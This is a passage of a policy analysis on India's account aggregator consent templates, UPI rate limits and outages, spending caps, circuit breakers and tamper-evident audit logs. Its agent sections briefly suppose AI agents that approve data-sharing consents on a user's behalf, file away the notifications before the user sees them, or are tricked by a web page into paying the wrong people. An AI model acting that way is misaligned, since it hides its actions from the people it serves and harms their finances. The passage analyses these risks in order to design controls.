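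Banks may repeat the check but don't have to, and they are in a worse position to do it. As Sahamati (2025) explained to them in May, consent requests do not carry the template's number, so a bank has to work out from the other fields which template applies. That isn't always easy, because a single purpose code covers loan monitoring, loan collection, vendor checks and several other uses, each with its own limits.

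The limits have exceptions. A firm whose purpose has no template can propose one and keep requesting data in the meantime, while the aggregators treat its requests as exceptions. For short-term loans, consent may last until three months after the loan ends, in case the borrower defaults. Such exceptions are reasonable, but the first gives a firm a motive to describe its purpose as new.

The legal status of the templates remained unsettled. The same presentation that threatened firms with rejection also said that the guidelines were "not a compliance mandate" and that the limits were not mandatory ceilings. Sahamati's FAQs now say the limits are mandatory. Both descriptions can be true. The Reserve Bank hasn't made the templates law, but they are almost mandatory in practice because a firm that ignores them gets no data through an aggregator that applies the check.

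The arrangement therefore depends on all the aggregators maintaining their checks. In the business model Jain described in 2021, an aggregator could charge the requesting firm or the customer. An aggregator paid by lenders has a reason to let their requests through, and if one of the seventeen registered companies quietly relaxed its checks, firms that wanted more data could move to it. Voluntary checks by the banks would offer some protection, but a Reserve Bank rule would offer more, because the Reserve Bank can cancel an aggregator's registration.

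### What followed

The checks went live on 1 June 2025, according to Sahamati's newsletter, *Varta* (2025), and the FAQs confirm that aggregators have validated requests in real time since then.

It is harder to establish how much they changed. The aggregators had promised reports on adoption, and their software produces figures on the share of requests rejected, by firm and by purpose, but neither the FAQs nor Srikanta's April 2026 presentation includes these figures. Sahamati's own before-and-after comparison for personal finance apps doesn't measure the change either. It dates from November 2024, before enforcement began, and its "after" column lists the template's limits rather than what apps did.

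Growth figures offer some indirect evidence that tighter limits did not stifle the network's growth, which was the main risk of enforcing them. The newsletter reported 232 million completed consents and 169 million linked accounts at the end of May 2025, and in 2026 the totals passed 500 million and 310 million. Sahamati's blog post *Fair Use Explained* (May 2026) describes people sharing financial data for employment disclosures, government programmes and vendor vetting, so the library of templates has had to grow beyond lending and budgeting.

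If the aggregators' software works as described, it binds every firm that sends a request, which is an advantage over the advisory templates however widely those are adopted. Sahamati's code of conduct, by contrast, is addressed to its members. The May 2025 newsletter reported that 34 institutions had joined in a membership drive. At the time, 671 firms were using the rail to request data.

The weakest part of the check is that the firm declares its own purpose. A lender deciding on a loan may fetch data once, under a consent that lasts a month. A personal finance app may fetch it 45 times a month for a year. A lender that also offers a budgeting dashboard could therefore get far more data by asking for consent under the personal finance template. The FAQs forbid this when the customer has come for a loan, even if the firm's compliance department approves. But the aggregator's software accepts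 the request because it is well within the limits for personal finance. Sahamati does not verify whether a use suits a firm's licence and leaves that to the firm.

Human scrutiny covers part of this gap. By November 2024 more than 600 institutions had joined the network, and Sahamati had screened each one when it joined. In more than 20 cases it had also asked for an explanation of how the intended use fitted the firm's licence. One applicant, which held only a sub-broker's licence, eventually withdrew. This screening is much closer to certification than to a built-in control, and its result depends on what the firm discloses.

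### After delivery

The aggregators can reject a request whose data life is longer than a month, but after that month they rely on the lender to stop using the data because they cannot enforce the limit themselves.

The same is true of most limits on use. The Reserve Bank forbids a firm to use or disclose the information except as the artefact specifies, so misuse breaks a binding rule. But nothing on the rail detects misuse, a gap Matthan had pointed out. Jain made the same criticism and noted that banks had to log the data they shared, while the firms that received it had no equivalent duty. An investigator who suspected a lender of misuse could easily establish what data the lender received, but would need the lender's own records to find out what it did with that data.

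Loan monitoring shows how the work is divided between lenders and aggregators. A lender often asks for permission to monitor the borrower's account when it asks for the statements it needs to decide on the loan. If it then refuses the loan, it still has consent to watch the account of someone who owes it nothing. To address this, Sahamati says the lender must tell the applicant that monitoring will begin only if it pays out the loan, must configure its systems to fetch data only while the loan is active, and must offer rejected applicants a way to revoke the consent. It also says the aggregator should regularly notify customers about fetches and active consents. The aggregator controls only these notifications. The rest depends on the lender, because the aggregator doesn't know whether a loan exists.

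The rail could enforce some of this. Under the code of conduct, firms with a recurring consent should fetch only data that is new since their last successful fetch. Each data request includes dates, so an aggregator could in principle compare it with the previous one. In November 2024, Sahamati still had to establish with the aggregators whether this was technically feasible. Deletion is harder to verify because it produces no message to check. A firm could send a signed confirmation of deletion, but a dishonest firm could sign a false one. An audit of the firm's databases would be better evidence, though copies are easy to hide.

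Deletion will become more complicated in May 2027, when the main duties under India's data protection act take effect. The act's rules will then require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the customer asks for deletion. A lender could comply with both the rules and the template only by storing the statements for a year without using them after the first month, which an outsider could not distinguish from keeping them for use.

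### What people know when they approve

The system depends on the customer's approval, but some of the screens that collected it were flawed. In its 2024 presentation, Sahamati showed a screen that treated ten seconds of inactivity as consent. Others left out details that the customer needed for an informed choice, or combined two consents in a single accept button. Sahamati had suggested improvements to more than 60 such customer journeys by then, but it did not say how common each fault was.

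These faults matter more than their number suggests, because the rest of the rail cannot correct them. A customer who puts the phone down for ten seconds produces the same properly signed artefact as one who reads every line. The bank will check the signature, the dates and the aggregator's credentials and find them all in order. According to Srikanta's 2026 presentation, firms must put clear accept and reject buttons on every screen and must not use automatic approval. Enforcing these rules requires someone to inspect the screens.

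Between November 2023 and January 2024, CGAP surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 smartphone users in India. Only 12% recognised either the term "account aggregator" or a description of the idea, and about 2% recalled using one for a loan. In a similar survey in Brazil, more than half of respondents knew about that country's equivalent. Among the Indian respondents unwilling to use an aggregator, 73% were uncomfortable with a third party handling their data, even though the system added a third party to build trust.

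CGAP, working with Sahamati, repeated the exercise in late 2024 with 1,860 smartphone users. *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that 30% of those who had not used an aggregator for a loan now recognized the service when the interviewer described it. The gap in awareness between men and women widened over the year from three percentage points to ten. Awareness was 35% among people with at least an upper secondary education and 18% among the rest. Of those who had used an aggregator to share data for a loan, 85% called the experience good or very good.

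None of this measures understanding. Low awareness among people who have never used the system is not very worrying, as few people could describe how a card payment works either. A borrower can be happy with a quick loan without knowing that the lender may look at the account five times a month until the loan is repaid. A better test would ask people, a day after they approved a request, what they had agreed to and for how long. About a fifth of respondents in the second survey said that sharing their bank statements had been a condition of getting the loan, which bears on how free their choice was.

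The bluntest criticism has come from inside the industry. In December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, said that customers give one consent for everything and that "nobody understands the fine print". PTI's *SBI MD* (2025) reports that Tewari also thought the fintech sector's self-regulatory bodies had failed to solve the problem, and warned that regulators might impose a ban if the industry didn't build proper safeguards.

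This is hard to reconcile with Sahamati's rules, under which each purpose needs its own artefact and a combined consent breaks the code. Tewari spoke six months after the automatic checks began. Perhaps some firms were still bundling purposes in ways the software couldn't detect, such as declaring one purpose and using the data for several. Or customers may accept several separate consents in a row and experience them as one. Tewari gave no figures, and the State Bank has its own interests as a participant, since other lenders use aggregators to look at its customers' accounts. But both explanations are plausible, and a limit on fetches wouldn't fix either problem.

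Some of Jain's earlier proposals would help customers understand what they are agreeing to share. Customers could preview the data before the bank releases it, and people who struggle with the app could talk to a trained person. A preview seems especially useful because customers may not realize that "14 months of transactions" includes a payment to a fertility clinic. But a preview would also slow down the process, and speed is its main attraction.

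### Consent managers beyond finance

India is now extending the idea to personal data in all sectors. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates consent managers, which let people handle their consents for many apps and websites in one place. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts these managers, which owe their duties to the individual, with the consent tools on European websites, which serve the company that installs them.

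The registration framework took effect on 13 November 2026, and the IT ministry opened an application portal the next day. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least Rs 20 million, the same minimum the Reserve Bank sets for account aggregators. Most of the law is not yet in force. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that individuals' rights, companies' duties and the penalty process begin on 13 May 2027. The provisions that let people act through a consent manager also start then, so a company that registers now can do little except prepare.

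It may not be able to register yet either, because the Data Protection Board, which has to assess the applications, had no members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reports that the ministry invited candidates for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, and that an official said the appointments were still not final as of 14 November. The portal was ready before there was a board to review the applications submitted through it. Six months is enough time to appoint a board, but the new members will start with a backlog and no experience, just as the rest of the law comes into force.

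The government also intends outsiders to check consent managers. Kazia, Sinha and Agarwal (2025), who are lawyers, note in *Consent managers* that the draft rules required independent certification of each platform's technical and organisational measures. They see account aggregators as the obvious model for consent managers.

Consent managers resemble account aggregators but often have less control over data. An account aggregator sits between a lender and a bank, and the bank will not release data through it without a valid artefact. Many apps, however, collect data directly from the user's phone or from what the user types. A consent manager can record that the user has withdrawn consent and notify the company, but the company already has the data and can access it without anyone's permission. Whether the company obeys then depends on the Board and its penalties. Consent managers also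 have no equivalent yet of the fair use templates, and agreeing on templates for every sector would take much more work than agreeing on thirteen for finance.

### When an agent asks, or approves

AI agents could appear at either end of a consent request. Suppose the maker of the grocery agent wants it to check the household's bank balance before ordering. The Reserve Bank lets only firms registered and supervised by a financial regulator request data, so an ordinary software company would need a licence or a licensed partner. This rule excludes most agent makers at the outset, whether or not their products are safe.

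With a licensed partner, the templates would apply to the agent as they do to any other software, and nobody would need to know that it was an AI. An agent that checked the balance every hour would try to fetch data about 720 times a month, and under the personal finance template it would use up its 45 fetches before the end of the second day. That template may not be the right one, however. Srikanta describes the personal finance purpose as insights, budgeting and planning, and firms must get a separate consent before they lead the customer into any other service. An agent that reads the balance and then spends the money probably goes beyond that purpose, but the aggregator would see only that it had read the balance.

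Customers can also bypass the licence. Aggregators are allowed to give customers their own data, and one of Sahamati's templates exists for this purpose. A customer could download the statements and give them to any agent, and no template, data life or purpose code would then constrain the agent.

An agent that gives consent raises harder problems. The Reserve Bank requires explicit consent from the customer, defined as a person who has a contract with the aggregator. Its rules don't specify whether that person can leave the decision to software. Sahamati's ban on automatic approval is about screen design, but an agent that always taps "accept" would also defeat its purpose. An agent that can operate the user's phone and read its messages could log in, enter the one-time password and approve the request. The resulting artefact would be indistinguishable from one the user had approved in person,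 because it has no field for who or what gave the approval.

The notification could fail in the same way. Every use of an artefact triggers a message to the address listed in it, and that message is the customer's best chance of noticing an unwanted consent. If the agent manages that inbox, it may file the message away before the customer sees it.

Agents might still give better consent than people do. The artefact is machine-readable, so an agent can read all of it instantly, compare it with the template and notice that a lender wants 14 months of statements when its competitors ask for six. The agent could refuse or ask for a narrower request, which would give customers some of the bargaining power that Jain found missing. That would address Tewari's complaint about the fine print better than redesigning the screen again. But the agent would have to act in the customer's interest, and a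 developer that earns a commission on each loan might build one that approves requests too readily.

Agents would also remove an informal limit on data sharing, which is that people find consent requests tedious. A borrower might apply to two or three lenders, but an agent looking for the best rate could apply to forty in a few minutes, and each could receive 14 months of transactions. Every request would comply with the template, because the templates limit each consent but not the number of consents a person gives. After a month, all forty lenders would be due to stop using the data, and no one could use the rail to check whether they had.

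The Reserve Bank could deal with part of this without new technology. It has the power to add fields to the artefact, including one that could identify an agent and refer to the customer's standing instructions, much as a mandate does for payments. The instructions might allow the agent to share six months of statements with at most five lenders before the end of the month. An aggregator could refuse the sixth request, provided that it handled all the requests or that aggregators shared a count. The agent would also have to identify itself. To catch one that posed as its user, aggregators would need proof that a human was present, such as a fingerprint, and customers would have to put up with giving it at each approval.

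## Rate limits and spending caps

The fair use templates limit how often a firm may fetch one customer's financial records. UPI has similar limits, which NPCI introduced in 2025 after banks' software overloaded the network. Nobody has blamed AI agents for those failures, but a bank's program that keeps repeating a request causes much the same trouble as a faulty agent would.

### How a rate limit works

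One common design works like a jar of tokens. The jar holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* each minute until it is full. Each request uses one token, and when the jar is empty the system refuses or delays further requests. A sender can therefore make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* minutes. If the jar holds ten tokens and gains one a minute, a sender can make up to ten requests at once but no more than 70 in an hour.

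A simpler design counts requests over a fixed period and then starts again from zero. This is easier to explain to customers, but it allows a burst around the reset. If the grocery agent's limit of Rs 2,000 resets every Monday, the agent can spend Rs 2,000 on Sunday night and another Rs 2,000 on Monday morning. A limit on any seven consecutive days prevents this, but the software has to store each payment for a week.

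A spending cap works the same way, with rupees in place of tokens. Both kinds of limit are cheap to run because the operator doesn't need to know what a request is for. For the same reason, they restrict how fast and how much an agent can act, but not for what purpose. An agent that sends Rs 1,900 a week to a fraudster passes the same check as one that buys rice, and after a year the fraudster has Rs 98,800. The most a user can lose is the cap multiplied by the number of periods before someone notices. A weekly cap therefore protects a household that reads its bank statement every month much better than one that never reads it.

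### The outages of March and April 2025

A typical UPI payment takes about ten steps between the banks, the apps and NPCI, according to Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025). If the confirmation is slow, a bank can send a "check transaction" request to find out whether the payment went through. Each check adds work to a network that may already be overloaded. If the bank's software repeats the check until it gets an answer, a short delay produces more checks, which lengthen the delay.

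UPI suffered outages on 26 March, 31 March, 2 April and 12 April 2025 (Kawale, 2025, *UPI outages*). The last was the longest. According to Gupta (2025), in *UPI outage caused due to certain banks, says NPCI*, NPCI told its partner banks that some banks had flooded the system with status checks, including checks on old payments, without waiting for replies. Only about half of payments succeeded for two hours, and about 80% for the next three. NPCI tried to isolate the problem by taking certain sites out of use, but this helped only a little. It applied a temporary fix at around 4:15 pm, and payments were back to normal by 4:40. Although NPCI writes the network's rules, it was in the weak position of urging the bank responsible to stop sending the checks.

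This explanation fits the 12 April outage better than the earlier ones. Inc42's *UPI Suffers Second Outage In A Week* reports that NPCI blamed the 26 March outage on "intermittent technical issues" and another, about a week later, on fluctuating success rates at some banks. The explanations may be compatible, since a slowdown at one bank could have triggered a surge of status checks at others, but there is little evidence that status checks caused all four outages.

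Accounts also differ on whether the banks broke a rule. According to an internal NPCI report cited in Outlook Money's *NPCI Tightens UPI API Rules From August 1 After Repeated Outages* (2025), some banks had ignored an existing limit of three checks per payment, 90 seconds apart. A senior banker told Business Standard that there was no limit at the time. Another participant told Business Standard that any existing limits went unenforced "since the ecosystem works with trusted partners", which may explain why the report and the banker disagree.

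NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API's* (2020) had allowed banks to use such requests only to process customers' transactions, to manage risk and fraud, or for other purposes that NPCI specified, but it set no numerical limits. Whatever the rule was in April 2025, NPCI's software accepted the excess requests, so banks got the same service whether or not they followed the rule.

### Caps that banks apply themselves

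NPCI first responded with a notice in late April. It required banks to wait 90 seconds before the first status check and make at most three, as IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit 'check transaction' API usage* reported. A broader circular on 21 May covered ten types of request and set a deadline of 31 July. Upstox's *Balance checks to autopay mandates* (2025) quotes the circular at length, and Khanduri's *NPCI Guidelines On UPI And API Usage* (2025) summarises some of the lesser limits.

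| Request | Limit |
|---|---|
| Balance check | 50 a day for each customer on each app |
| List of accounts linked to a phone number | 25 a day for each customer on each app |
| Status check | Three per payment, the first after 90 seconds |
| Automatic debit under a mandate | One attempt and up to three retries, outside peak hours |
| List of verified merchants | Once a day, outside peak hours |

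During peak hours, from 10 am to 1 pm and from 5 pm to 9:30 pm, banks must also restrict any request that the customer did not initiate. A status check sent by a bank's server clearly falls under this rule, but it is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that checks the balance at noon because its user told it three months earlier to look after the groceries. If banks count such checks as the customer's requests, the peak-hour restriction does not apply to them.

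The circular left banks and payment firms to apply the limits. Kawale reports in *NPCI steps up UPI vigil to prevent future disruptions in core network* that NPCI "may also impose rate limits" itself. Payment firms had until 31 August to sign an undertaking that their systems queue and rate-limit automated requests. Banks that serve merchants also need a yearly audit from an auditor approved by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. A firm that doesn't comply risks penalties, restricted access or a ban on signing up new customers.

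The 2025 caps were only partly a built-in control. Each bank's own software enforces the limit, and to confirm that it works, NPCI relies on a signed promise and an annual visit by an auditor the bank engages. Putting the limit there makes engineering sense because a request the bank stops never reaches the shared network, whereas NPCI has to use some capacity to receive a request before it can refuse it. But the bank's limiter may fail along with the rest of its software, and faulty behaviour at banks was the problem on 12 April. A second limit at NPCI would cover that case.

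NPCI has since gained a way to stop individual payment apps directly. Banks must now give each app its own block of internet addresses, according to *NPCI authorised fewer new third-party UPI apps in 2025 after April outage* (Kawale, 2025). Previously, a bank might run several apps through one block, so NPCI couldn't stop one without stopping the others. An industry source told Kawale that a rate limit at NPCI would have to use these addresses. Cutting off an app stops all its users, but it doesn't depend on the bank's cooperation.

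NPCI also became more careful about which apps it lets in. It authorised 13 new apps in 2025, five of them only for closed groups of users, compared with 18 that went fully live in 2024. From their first day, new apps now have to meet standards that older apps reached over several years of updates.

### Results since the caps

In *Scaling UPI*, a policy note for the Indian think tank IMPRI, Shinde says the limits have stabilised the network but gives no before-and-after figures. NPCI's public downtime log shows 100% uptime from May to August 2025. The caps took effect only in August, so they can't explain the first three of those months, though the April limit on status checks might. But the log also shows 100% uptime in each of the 37 months before March 2025, with no enforced limit, so four good months are weak evidence that the limits helped.

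The log also overstates the network's reliability. It lists uptime for April 2025 as 99.72%, which is exactly what 120 minutes of downtime in a 43,200-minute month produces. NPCI therefore seems to have counted the two hours in which half of payments failed and left out the three hours in which a fifth failed. Including those would lower the figure to 99.31%. The log shows no downtime for February 2024, although Inc42 reports that UPI went down across the country that month because of what NPCI called technical issues at partner banks. The log evidently measures NPCI's own systems rather than whether customers could pay.

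Customers still face outages. Outlook Money's *UPI Cleanup Drive* (2026) reports that 11 banks had downtime in February 2026, including about 14 hours in total at Bank of India, and that the government was pressing banks to reduce failed payments. On 30 November 2026, people in Mysuru temporarily could not use UPI or withdraw cash. Star of Mysore's *Server glitch hits UPI transactions* (2026) attributes this to a server problem, without specifying whose. Neither report mentions another flood of status checks, which is mildly encouraging, but a cap on requests would not help a bank whose own servers have failed.

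The caps also burden people who never caused a problem. Traders and small businesses that check their balance all day may run out of checks, though banks must now include the balance in each payment notification. The limits on automatic debits are a bigger nuisance. Republic World's *Morning UPI Failures* (2026) warns that a loan instalment scheduled for 10:30 am is likely to fail. It also reports that NPCI began enforcing the time windows for these debits in May 2026, nine months after they were due to take effect. Shinde notes that compliance is also harder for small payment firms because they have fewer engineers to monitor their traffic.

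### How caps add up

The daily limit of 50 balance checks applies to each app, so a customer with two apps can make 100. A customer who installed all 45 third-party apps that Kawale counts on UPI could make 2,250 checks a day, but hardly anyone would. The number of customers has a larger effect on total traffic. The head of PhonePe, the largest app, puts UPI's users at 450 million. If each made 50 checks a day on a single app, the network would receive 22.5 billion checks a day, about 27 times the average number of daily payments in November 2026.

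UPI can handle balance checks because most people make a few a day at most. An agent that checked every half hour would make 48 a day and stay within the limit. If most users had such an agent, the network could collapse even though every agent complied. The cap on status checks is more reliable because it allows only three per payment, however many apps or agents there are, and an operator can build enough capacity for that.

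Money adds up in the same way. If *N* agents each have a spending cap of *C*, the total exposure is *N* × *C*, so one million agents capped at Rs 10,000 each could lose Rs 10 billion. How realistic that loss is depends on whether the agents fail separately or together. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of wasting its full Rs 10,000. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 agents fail each day and lose about Rs 10 million in total, which an insurer could price easily. If all the agents run on the same model and share one fault, the average daily loss is the same, but the full Rs 10 billion is lost in a single day about once every three years.

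Agents from one developer are likely to share faults, because they run the same model and receive the same updates. A web page that tricks one will probably trick many. Even where a bank reserves a user's money in advance for an agent to spend, this limits only that user's loss.

To limit total spending by a million agents to Rs 100 million using individual caps alone, an operator would have to set each cap at Rs 100, which is too low for a typical grocery order. The operator needs an aggregate limit, a cap on what all the agents in a group can spend together. A circuit breaker enforces this limit by automatically halting the whole group once total spending crosses a threshold.

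A breaker has to cover a group of the right size. On IANS's figures for November, UPI carries a little over Rs 1 trillion a day. A loss of Rs 10 billion would be about 1% of that, so it probably wouldn't trip a breaker set on the network's total. A breaker on one developer's agents would be more likely to trip. If a million households each spend Rs 2,000 a week through the same grocery agent, the normal total is about Rs 12 million an hour. A breaker set at Rs 50 million an hour allows for busy evenings, and a sudden fault would trip it after losses of about Rs 50 million, or 0.5% of the Rs 10 billion, plus any payments already in progress.

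The breaker can also stop agents that are working properly. On the evening before Diwali, legitimate orders might reach Rs 50 million in an hour and trip it, stopping a million agents. Grocery orders would only be delayed, but an agent that buys medicine or books the last seat on a train may not get a second chance. An attacker could also trip the breaker on purpose to stop a rival's agents. Raising the threshold reduces both problems but allows larger losses before the breaker trips. A milder breaker would ask users to approve each payment until someone had found the fault. Neither version catches slow losses, such as a fault that wastes Rs 20 million an hour, because they stay below the threshold.

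The operator also has to know which agents belong together. NPCI's separate addresses identify the app, which is only a rough guide to this because two apps may use the same underlying model and one app may host agents from several developers.

NPCI already has one aggregate limit but has not yet enforced it. In November 2020 it capped each app at 30% of UPI's payments over a rolling three months, citing risks to the network. An app that reaches the limit must stop signing up new users. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). NPCI has extended the deadline twice and will probably do so again in December. It is hard to enforce a limit that would make the two most popular apps turn away new users.

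PhonePe's chief technology officer told the newspaper that systemic risk was "a solved engineering problem", since customers can switch to another app. That reasonably addresses the risk of PhonePe going offline, but it is less convincing if the app stays online and its agents keep paying the wrong people.

### What stock markets learned earlier

Stock exchanges have had to control fast automated software for decades. Since 2011, the Market Access Rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's software must refuse orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must control these checks itself, even when a customer's program generates the orders. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

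Such a rule failed at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 findings, a technician had not copied new trading code to one of eight servers, and a signal meant for the new code activated an old, defective function there. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

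Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and also found fault with its chief executive's certification. The case is a bad precedent for rules like NPCI's, which leave limits to each member and rely on the member's assurance that they work. A working limit on the total position would have stopped the trading early, but a limit on the size of each order would have achieved little because the individual orders were small.

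The market-wide circuit breakers didn't stop Knight's losses either, because they respond to a fall in the whole market. Under current US rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. Falls of 7% triggered halts four times in March 2020. Knight lost enough to threaten its survival, but moved the index far less than 7%. Similarly, a million faulty agents could lose Rs 10 billion without standing out on UPI.

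Badly chosen thresholds can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. It closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the breaker. One explanation is that investors who saw the limit approaching rushed to sell before trading stopped. Shoppers would have less reason to rush, but an agent designed to secure scarce tickets might well learn to spend early if it expected a halt.

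India's rules for retail trading algorithms come closer to what a payment network might need for agents. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, issued them in February 2025, and they took full effect in April 2026. Companies that sell algorithms to retail investors must register with an exchange and work through a broker, which is responsible for them. Each algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange. Investors who write their own programs need to register them only if the programs exceed a threshold, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders a second. Programs must connect from a fixed internet address, and an exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop all orders with a particular identifier.

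The speed threshold spares hobbyists most of the paperwork, but it would miss the shared fault described above. If a million clients each send one order a minute, each is far below ten a second, yet together they send almost 17,000 a second. The identifier is more useful here because an exchange can add up the orders from one algorithm across all its users and stop them together. But if thousands of investors copy a free program and run it as their own, each copy stays under the threshold, so nobody has to register it, and the exchange may have no identifier that connects the copies.

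## Audit logs

Caps on speed and spending miss faults that stay small, such as an agent that pays the wrong shop Rs 300 every week. Somebody has to find these faults afterwards in a record of what happened. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across companies, has four layers that block requests and a fifth, for logging, that "blocks nothing".

An audit log constrains people and companies only if it is complete, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and each entry can be traced to a person or company that can answer for it. Somebody also has to read it, and misconduct has to have consequences. Completeness matters because leaving out an entry is easier than forging one. Cryptography largely solves the problem of tampering and helps show who made an entry, but it does much less to ensure that the log is complete, that somebody reads it, or that misconduct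 has consequences.

### How a log reveals tampering

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short value called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. No one has a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. If an auditor holds the hash of a payment of Rs 1,900, the operator cannot later pass off a record of Rs 900 as the original.

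The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. ATI uses a chain and signs each entry with the organisation's key. If someone edits an old entry or removes one from the middle, the hashes no longer match. But the hashes still match if someone removes entries from the end, or if the organisation rebuilds the entire chain with its own key. An outsider can detect either change if they already have a copy of the latest hash, so the operator should publish it regularly.

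To check one payment against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. With eight payments, it works as follows:

1. The operator hashes each payment, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on.
3. It does the same with the four results, which gives H1234 and H5678.
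4. It hashes those two together to get the root, a single hash that depends on all eight payments, and then signs and publishes the root.

Suppose a bank wants proof that the log contains payment 3. The operator sends it three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The bank hashes its own copy of the payment and combines the result with H4 to get H34. It then combines H34 with H12 to get H1234, and H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the bank has confirmed that the payment is in the log without seeing the other seven payments.

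Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. UPI's 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 are fewer than 2³⁵ (about 34.4 billion), so a proof for any one of them needs at most 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes. For a full year of payments at that rate, a proof would need at most 39 hashes.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. It needs at most one more hash than the limit above, according to *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a technical specification for logging website certificates. An operator that has deleted an old payment cannot produce this proof for a root it published earlier.

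A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one root to the bank and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the log to that extent. The bank and the regulator could catch the operator by comparing roots, which is easy because each root is so small. But no proof can reveal a payment that the operator never logged, or show that a logged payment was what the customer wanted.

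### Website certificates

The best working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms that the site's operator controls its address. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless or hacked one can issue a certificate for someone else's site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack motivated the public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

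If certificate authorities could ignore the log, it would miss the worst certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and browsers reject certificates that lack one. Chrome requires logging for all certificates issued after April 2018, and desktop Firefox has required it since version 135, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. This control, built into the browser, keeps the log nearly complete, at least for certificates that browsers will accept.

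In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. According to the digital rights group EFF, this was the first misissued certificate of its kind discovered through Certificate Transparency's public logs. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google then found several more in a few minutes using the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Its first report had covered less than 1% of the total. The case is good evidence for public logs because outsiders quickly found certificates that the company's own investigation had missed.

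Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In 2017, an investigation into a separate incident found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a harsher penalty, under which Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec's old infrastructure by October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business. Google could impose this penalty because websites need to work in Chrome, but few others who read logs have that much power.

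In a more recent case, Cloudflare took 18 months to notice unauthorised certificates that were all in the public logs. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare runs some of these logs itself and sells alerts to customers, but its own system did not send alerts for certificates of this type, and it had too many names to monitor for staff to keep up with manual checks. Outsiders reported the certificates, including Zhang (2025) in *Incident Report*, a post to a public mailing list. Cloudflare had misrouted two earlier private reports.

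It was also lucky that the certificates were logged at all. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not, so Fina had little reason to follow their logging rules.

### Estonia's record of who looked

X-Road, Estonia's data exchange, gives investigators signed and time-stamped evidence of which organisation requested which data. To find the employee behind a request, they depend on the organisation's own records. Estonians can see some of this activity through the Data Tracker on the state portal. But each database owner has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, so the tracker shows only the activity those connections cover.

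The tracker helps people catch snooping. Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate receives quite a few complaints each year from patients who have found an unfamiliar health worker in the health portal's tracker, according to its article *Mis saab, kui arstid teevad uudishimupäringuid?* (Kuutma, 2024). Some of these searches are mistakes and others are curiosity. In one case, dozens of employees at East Tallinn Central Hospital browsed a single patient's record. Patients can notice such searches because they know who has treated them, whereas an auditor would see only a hospital employee opening a hospital record.

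Official penalties for snooping can be small. In August 2020 the Inspectorate fined a police officer €48 for searching a police database for private purposes, one of the smallest of more than 3,000 fines listed by Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*. The maximum fine for looking at someone's data without permission is now €1,600. AKI's *2025 Aastaraamat*, the Inspectorate's annual report, records the most complaints in the agency's history, budget cuts and continuing legal difficulties with imposing fines. Colleagues and employers may still punish snooping more severely, but the official penalty is a weak deterrent.

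Soon after the tracker opened, it also exposed improper searches that no official had decided to make. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes software that automatically and unlawfully looked up a patient's close relatives, and displayed them with their identity codes, whenever a family doctor opened the patient's file. A rule against searching out of curiosity would not have helped, because the doctor had only opened a file as usual. The people who could stop the searches were the software's designers. An agent that gathers more data than its task requires would present the same problem.

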